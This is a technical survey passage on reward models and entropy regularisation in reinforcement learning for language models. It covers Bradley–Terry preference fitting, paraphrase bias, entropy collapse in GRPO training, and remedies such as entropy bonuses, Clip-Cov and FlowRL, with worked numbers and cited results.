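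How serious this is depends on why people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every reply, as in the models of Thurstone and McFadden, the fitted reward generally ranks replies by their average reward. They also note that optimizing average reward can be dangerous because it gives the most weight to people with extreme preferences. Their theorem shows that developers who pool annotators' comparisons are using a voting rule, often without having chosen it.

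Their own method estimates a distribution of rewards for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward model's data did not show which criterion applied to each comparison. The test included jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
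|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, lowest 1% of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating a distribution helped only when the researchers also scored each reply by a pessimistic estimate, which penalises replies that the two kinds of annotator would judge differently. These figures describe the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on those models.

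### Nearly identical replies

The paraphrase problem, in which copies of an answer get extra probability, can also distort the fitted reward. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) suppose that 60% of people like one kind of reply and 40% like another. An annotator chooses among three replies, two of the popular kind and one of the other. People who like the popular kind split between its two examples, so the three replies get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A Boltzmann model fitted to these choices gives the less popular kind a reward that is higher by log(4/3), or 0.29. At λ = 0.1, that difference multiplies its odds by 18.

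With two replies, one of each kind, the choices split 60 to 40 and the fitted reward ranks them correctly. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method with pairs. It becomes a problem when developers ask annotators to choose from longer lists. For lists of three, Xu and colleagues' condition for failure simplifies to

share of people who like the popular kind < (1 + ζ)/3

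where ζ is how often the model already writes that kind. If ζ is 0.8, the threshold is 60%, and for lists of four it rises to 66%. Perversely, a model that already writes mostly popular replies is more likely to learn the wrong lesson.

They also tried this with a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 gave informative replies, GPT-3.5 gave short ones, and simulated annotators preferred GPT-4's about 70% of the time. The reward model picked the preferred reply in about 70% of tests when trained on pairs, but did worse than chance when trained on lists with three replies from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. The experiment used a single prompt, so it shows that the failure can happen in practice but not how often.

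Some other training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, treats a reply's log-probability as its reward. Suppose annotators prefer one kind of reply to another 60–40 in each pair, but there are 10 equivalent replies of the preferred kind and 100 of the other. Matching the annotators' preferences then gives the preferred kind a total probability of only 13%. DPO avoids this because it divides each probability by π0, which acts as a base measure. If π0 spreads its probability over the paraphrases, extra paraphrases don't give their content more weight.

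### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, because finding the best reply only requires ranking the replies correctly. They instead propose an ordinary classifier that takes one reply at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets. In each test, a language model generated 500 replies to a prompt, and a stronger reward model scored the reply that the trained reward model rated highest. The classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, while Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. To vary the error rate, they generated labels from the Bradley–Terry formula. Bradley–Terry was therefore the correct model of the annotators in these tests, but it still did worse than the classifiers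 in some of them.

However, picking the best of 500 replies depends only on the order of their rewards, while training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between them. With λ = 1 and a uniform π0, changing the rewards of three replies from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1.9 and 2 keeps their order but lowers the top reply's probability from 67% to 49%. A reward model that gets only the order right is therefore enough for picking the best of several replies, and for training in the limit as λ approaches 0, but not for RLHF in general.

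In the same experiments, comparing replies to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing replies to the same prompt, mainly because the replies then differ more in quality and are easier to label. The simulated annotators could score any reply on a single scale, but people might find it harder to compare replies to different prompts, such as a good poem and a good recipe.

### What developers use in 2026

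Bradley–Terry remains the default despite these criticisms. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical way to build a reward model, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it as the standard recipe, with labels from people, a prompted language model, or both.

Developers have modified the Boltzmann model of comparisons. When annotators also rate how much better a reply is, the method used for Llama 2 subtracts a margin from the difference in reward, so a strong preference requires a larger gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that such changes lack a model of how people produce these ratings and proposes ordinal regression, which includes one. Other developers use reward models that generate written judgments instead of a single score, as *RRC* (2026) describes.

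Training on preferences is now often one of several stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a sequence that begins with imitating good replies, continues with RLHF or DPO, and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the open OLMo models go through these stages, using DPO for the second.

Some projects add the two kinds of reward together, which brings back the problem of scale. *FLOORA* (2026), on a language model for architectural design, combines a reward model's unbounded score with checks whose values are bounded, so the developers had to rescale the score and test several scales.

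When a program supplies the whole reward, there are no annotators to model, so only the second use of the formula remains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with a λ of 0.001. If that penalty were the only constraint, the best policy would multiply π0's odds of a correct answer by exp(1000), or about 2 × 10^434. It would almost never give a wrong answer, and would choose among the correct ones in the same proportions as π0. Training lasted only 30 steps, so the actual policy also depends on how far it moved in those steps.

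## Entropy bonuses in policy-gradient training, from 1991 to language models

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 constrains a policy so little that the result depends mainly on how training shifts probability between actions. Most training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises expected reward fastest. Policies trained this way tend to lose most of their randomness early, often before training has sampled many alternatives. Since 1991, researchers have added an entropy bonus to the reward to counter this.

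### Why rewarding success concentrates probability

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes the basic method, REINFORCE. The agent acts, receives the total reward that follows, and makes its action more likely in proportion to that reward. Most later methods instead use the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward.

For a single choice, let the policy give each option a probability proportional to exp(z(a)), where z(a) is an adjustable score known as a logit. The gradient of the mean reward is then

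dE[r]/dz(a) = π(a) (r(a) − E[r])

The bracket is the advantage. The factor π(a) appears because the agent learns more often from the options it picks more often, and this can make other good options less likely. Suppose an equation has two roots, and a model earns a reward of 1 for giving either. It starts with probabilities of 40% and 10% for the roots and 50% for a wrong answer. If training follows the gradient in small steps, the roots are at 96% and 3% by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. If training only moved probability away from the wrong answer, the roots would keep their four-to-one ratio and end up near 80% and 20%.

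Natural policy gradients, a variant that measures step size by the change in the policy itself, remove the factor π(a). The log of the ratio between two probabilities then grows at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. From a uniform start, the policy after training for a time t is

π(a) ∝ exp(t r(a))

which is a Boltzmann policy with β = t. Longer training therefore raises β without limit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that maximising expected reward is itself the cause of collapse, and that too little exploration is an incomplete explanation. That seems right for options with different rewards. Two equally good options keep their ratio under the natural gradient, so in the example with two roots, the loss of the rarer one comes from the factor π(a).

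### The bonus from 1991 to 2019

In 1991 Ronald Williams and Jing Peng used REINFORCE to search for inputs that maximise a function, and added the policy's entropy to the objective to keep the search from settling too early. With a weight c on the entropy, the objective is E[r] + cH, and its optimum is the Boltzmann policy with β = 1/c. The bonus adds this term to the gradient for each logit:

c π(a) (−log π(a) − H)

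The entropy bonus pushes up the logit of any option that is more surprising than average. Suppose a policy over options worth 0, 1 and 2 gives the middle one a probability of 0.998 and the others 0.001 each. Without a bonus, the gradient on the best option's logit is 0.001. With a bonus coefficient of c = 1, it is 0.0079, almost eight times as large. The bonus also pushes up the worst option's logit, which the agent has to unlearn later.

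In 2016, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used the bonus in A3C, an algorithm that trained neural networks to play Atari games, and the 2017 paper on PPO included it as an option. These algorithms usually reward the entropy of each choice as the agent makes it. Soft actor-critic also rewards an action for the entropy of the choices that follow it.

Zafarali Ahmed and colleagues studied in 2019 why the bonus helps. They found that optimising a policy is difficult even with exact gradients, so noisy estimates can't be the only cause. In some simulated tasks, but not all, a more random policy made the objective smoother, which connected separate peaks and allowed larger steps. A designer who wants entropy only for this reason can shrink c to zero during training.

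### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a program checks the answers, a common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of several answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

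*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run that trained a small model to answer questions by searching for information. Its average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two candidates, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from 4.7% to 1.3%. The model's attempts at each question became more alike and earned similar rewards, so the advantages shrank and learning stalled. With GRPO, a group of eight answers contains both successes and failures 99% of the time when each answer has a 50% chance of success, but only 8% of the time when that chance is 99%.

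Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this in eleven models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. They fitted performance R as a function of entropy H:

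R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a model starts with an entropy of 0.3, for example, this formula puts 76% of the possible gain in the first 73% of the fall in entropy. It also implies a ceiling of b − a, which performance reaches when the entropy runs out.

The curve that Cui and colleagues fitted to entropy and performance doesn't establish that the gains come solely from the fall in entropy, which is how Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*. Entropy falls and performance rises during a run, so some curve will connect them whether or not one causes the other. Training that keeps entropy higher and still scores better would not fit the curve, and Cui and colleagues' remedies do score better than GRPO.

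Their explanation of why entropy falls is more general. Cui and colleagues trace the change to the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage. For a single choice under the natural gradient,

dH/dt = −Cov(log π, advantage)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two answers. Entropy falls at a rate of 0.198 if the more likely answer is correct and rises at the same rate if the other is correct. A model whose most likely answers are usually correct will therefore lose entropy as it learns.

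Some of that entropy loss is just the model learning which answers are right. Verma reports later runs in which low entropy went with productive learning, and advises tracking entropy together with accuracy on held-out questions. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that more severe entropy collapse goes with worse calibration, so the model's confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that the original model can catch up with the trained one when both get many attempts at each problem, which suggests that training mostly raised the probability of answers the model could already find.

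### Temperature, bonus and KL penalty

Engineers use three controls to keep a policy random, and they have different effects. The sampling temperature τ divides the logits before the model picks a token. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty change the objective. Suppose the options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training then approaches these policies:

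| Control | Option worth 0 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sampling temperature of 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus, c = 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Temperature makes no difference in the long run because the model can learn larger logits to offset it. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves this for a softmax policy that uses the same temperature τ for sampling and for computing its gradient. The scaled logits z/τ follow the same path as at τ = 1, but at 1/τ² times the speed. Under the natural gradient, the speed is also the same.

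Raising the temperature after training spreads the choices, but it makes bad alternatives more likely as well as good ones. In the example with two roots, a temperature of 2 would raise the probability of the rarer root from 3% to 14% and that of the wrong answer from 1% to 8%.

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes it out as

−KL(π‖π0) = H(π) + Σ π log π0

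The last term favours actions that are likely under the reference policy, and it is constant only if that policy is uniform. The best policy gives every action a positive probability as long as the reference policy does, and the paper argues that both the bonus and the penalty therefore prevent collapse. But with a λ as low as 0.001, the model will practically never choose an action whose reward is one unit below the best.

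### Training on the majority's answer

Collapse is especially likely when a model trains without known correct answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model samples a group of answers to each problem, and the reward goes to those that match the most common one. This favours the answer the model already gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

Hwang and Hwang analyse this for one problem at a time, with a fixed list of n answers, a separate logit for each and exact average gradients. In the simplest version, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, which is π(a) itself. With an entropy bonus of weight c, training can only come to rest at a policy that satisfies

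π(a) ∝ exp(π(a)/c)

This is a Boltzmann policy whose rewards are its own probabilities. The uniform policy always satisfies the equation, but it is stable only if c is above 1/n. Policies that give one answer a higher probability than the others exist only if c is below a second, higher threshold.

| Number of answers | Uniform policy is stable above | A single leader is possible up to |
|---|---|---|
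| 4 | 0.250 | 0.311 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.193 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.144 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.117 |

Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the starting point. With four answers and c = 0.28, if the other three answers are equally likely, a leading answer that starts below about 36% falls back to 25%, while one that starts higher grows to about 86%. Above the upper boundary, the bonus reverses even an existing collapse, but it leaves all answers equally likely. Hwang and Hwang checked the stability of the collapsed policies numerically but did not prove it. For the actual majority reward, with ten answers and groups of 16, they put the boundaries at 0.363 and 0.546.

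Temperature had no such boundaries. In 62 of 64 simulations with temperatures from 0.6 to 2, the policy collapsed onto the same answer. In one set, raising the training temperature from 1 to 2 cut the time to collapse from 950 steps to 100, with both policies evaluated at a temperature of 1. The model had learned larger logits to offset the higher training temperature, so its policy looked more concentrated when evaluated at 1.

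They also tested a bonus for rare answers, which pays an answer −log of its share of the group. Its average over the group is the entropy of the group's answers, and simple arithmetic gives the weight it needs. In a nearly collapsed group of G samples, G − 1 agree and one differs. The odd one out gets a bonus larger by c log(G − 1), and the others get a reward of 1 for agreeing, so the odd answer gains only if

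c > 1/log(G − 1)

which is 0.514 for groups of eight. If the algorithm adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, the threshold is about two to three times as high.

The test used a small mathematics model and 128 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model had collapsed on 66% to 79% of the eligible problems after 200 steps. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2%, while adding the same bonus after the division left the model collapsed on 62% to 77%.

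| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 32 | Correct when a reward model picks from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Trained without a bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained with a bonus of 0.6 | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved correct answers but eliminated nearly all the improvement on single attempts, and the untrained model still did best when a reward model picked the answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their model, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can't correct a wrong majority. Their theory doesn't account for real problems sharing the network's parameters. In one of their experiments, most questions collapsed together onto the same answer letter.

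### Large vocabularies and long answers

An entropy bonus on every token can also make long answers incoherent. A language model may have 150,000 tokens to choose from, and at most points only a few make sense. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRE* that a uniform bonus moves a little probability to each of the others. If it moves a total of ε at each token, an answer of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. When ε is 0.001, 60% of 512-token answers stay coherent, but under 2% of 4,096-token answers do.

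Answer length also changes the balance between reward and bonus. The model receives the reward once per answer and the bonus at every token, and the entropy of a single token can be as high as log 150,000, or 11.9. With c = 0.0001, the largest possible bonus is 0.6 for 512 tokens and 4.9 for 4,096. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so a long string of random tokens can score higher than a correct solution.

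Huang and colleagues tested the effect of answer length on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 helped when answers could have up to 512 tokens, but every weight did harm at 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it eliminated the 64% accuracy achieved without a bonus. The largest possible bonus is only a rough guide to harm. It was about 6 on the mathematics problems at 512 tokens with a weight of 0.001, which still helped. Training doesn't necessarily produce the random strings needed to reach that maximum.

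Verma had similar trouble with an entropy bonus on the search agent. A weak bonus let the collapse continue, and a strong one made the output incoherent. Verma concludes that no constant weight is stable, but one agent is limited evidence for such a general claim.

### Adding entropy only where it helps

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to compute entropy only over plausible tokens, either the two most likely or the smallest set with a total probability of 99%. They rescale those tokens' probabilities to add up to 1 before measuring entropy, so moving probability to the other 150,000 tokens doesn't increase the bonus. They report better results than PPO with or without an ordinary entropy bonus on mathematics, Countdown and a test of helpful and harmless replies.

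Other methods select positions in the answer. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that entropy is higher at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". In Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *PAEC*, the bonus goes mainly to positions where the plausible tokens are close in probability, and a penalty applies if the entropy there falls below a floor set early in training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores over five mathematics tests:

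| Method | Majority vote over several answers | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| Adaptive bonus on all tokens | 38.7 | 32.4 |
| PAEC | 41.6 | 32.7 |
| PAEC without the floor | 38.8 | – |
| PAEC without selecting positions | 38.3 | – |

The gain is mostly in majority votes. Three of the five tests come from the AIME competition and have only 30 problems each, so four or five problems could account for the lead over the adaptive bonus.

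Cui and colleagues change the update rather than the reward. Their Clip-Cov method drops from each update a few of the tokens with the highest covariance between probability and advantage, and their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to such tokens. According to *Recipe*, a user page for the open-source training library verl, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

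Verma used Clip-Cov on the search agent, with a setting that blocked about two tokens in 10,000. Entropy fluctuated and then declined slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750, without collapsing. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the best scores came from 36 questions and fell by 7 to 11 points when Verma repeated the test with 500.

### When the optimum itself is narrow

All these remedies treat collapse as something that goes wrong during training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual objectives often have narrow optima by construction, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent collapse.

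Under the best policy, π0 exp(r/λ), equally correct answers keep the proportions they had under π0, so a rare one stays rare. At λ = 0.001, a reward advantage of only 0.01 multiplies an answer's odds relative to another by exp(10), or about 22,000. The optimum is therefore diverse only if π0 already spreads its probability over the correct answers and their rewards are almost identical. GX-Chen and colleagues find that weak regularisation and equal rewards tend to give concentrated optima even with the KL divergence reversed, a version that many researchers expect to cover all the good answers.

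The penalty also does little to keep a policy at its optimum. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that it lowers the score for giving answers that π0 rarely gives, but not for omitting answers that π0 does give. In the example with two roots, the best policy for a small λ gives the common root 80% of the time and the other 20%, with a KL divergence of 0.69 from π0. A policy that gives only the common root has a divergence of 0.92. At λ = 0.001, their scores differ by 0.0002, too little to stop the drift towards the common root.

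*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the best policy may be one the network can't represent. Suppose the network can either give many different answers with 5% errors, or always give one correct answer that had a probability of 0.01 under the original model π0. If π0 is right half the time, the single-answer policy scores higher whenever the penalty weight λ is below about 0.012. The paper predicts, qualitatively, that a weak penalty can therefore lead to a policy that has lost almost all of the original model's variety.

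Designers can instead change the target distribution. For two correct answers, raising the rarer one's reward by λ times the log of how many times more likely the other is under π0 would make both equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which defines a target with many peaks and trains the policy towards it directly.

### Training towards the whole distribution

*FlowRL* (2025) trains a language model to match the full distribution of rewards, so that less common but valid lines of reasoning keep some probability. It uses flow balancing, a technique from generative modelling. In its simplest form, the model learns both a policy and an estimate of log Z, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of

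log Z + log π(a) = β r(a)

For options with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1, log Z is 2.41. The middle option has a log-probability of −1.41, and adding log Z gives its reward of 1. If the equation holds for every option, the policy is exactly the Boltzmann policy.

FlowRL scored on average 10.0% higher than GRPO and 5.1% higher than PPO on mathematics tests. As the derivation of the trade-off showed, FlowRL's target policy also maximises reward plus H/β, so it could be targeted with an entropy bonus of the right strength instead. Because GRPO and PPO mainly maximise reward, comparing FlowRL with them can't show how much of the gain came from its target and how much from its new training method.

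*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the advantage that common outcomes get from being sampled more often. If the algorithm holds the divided reward fixed while taking the gradient, it in effect maximises Σ r log π, and the best policy is proportional to the reward rather than to its exponential. Options with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 get probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and the two roots get one half each.

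This target has no β to tune, but it requires nonnegative rewards, and adding a constant to all of them changes the policy. Like the ordinary Boltzmann policy, it also gives an answer extra probability for each paraphrase that counts as a separate outcome.
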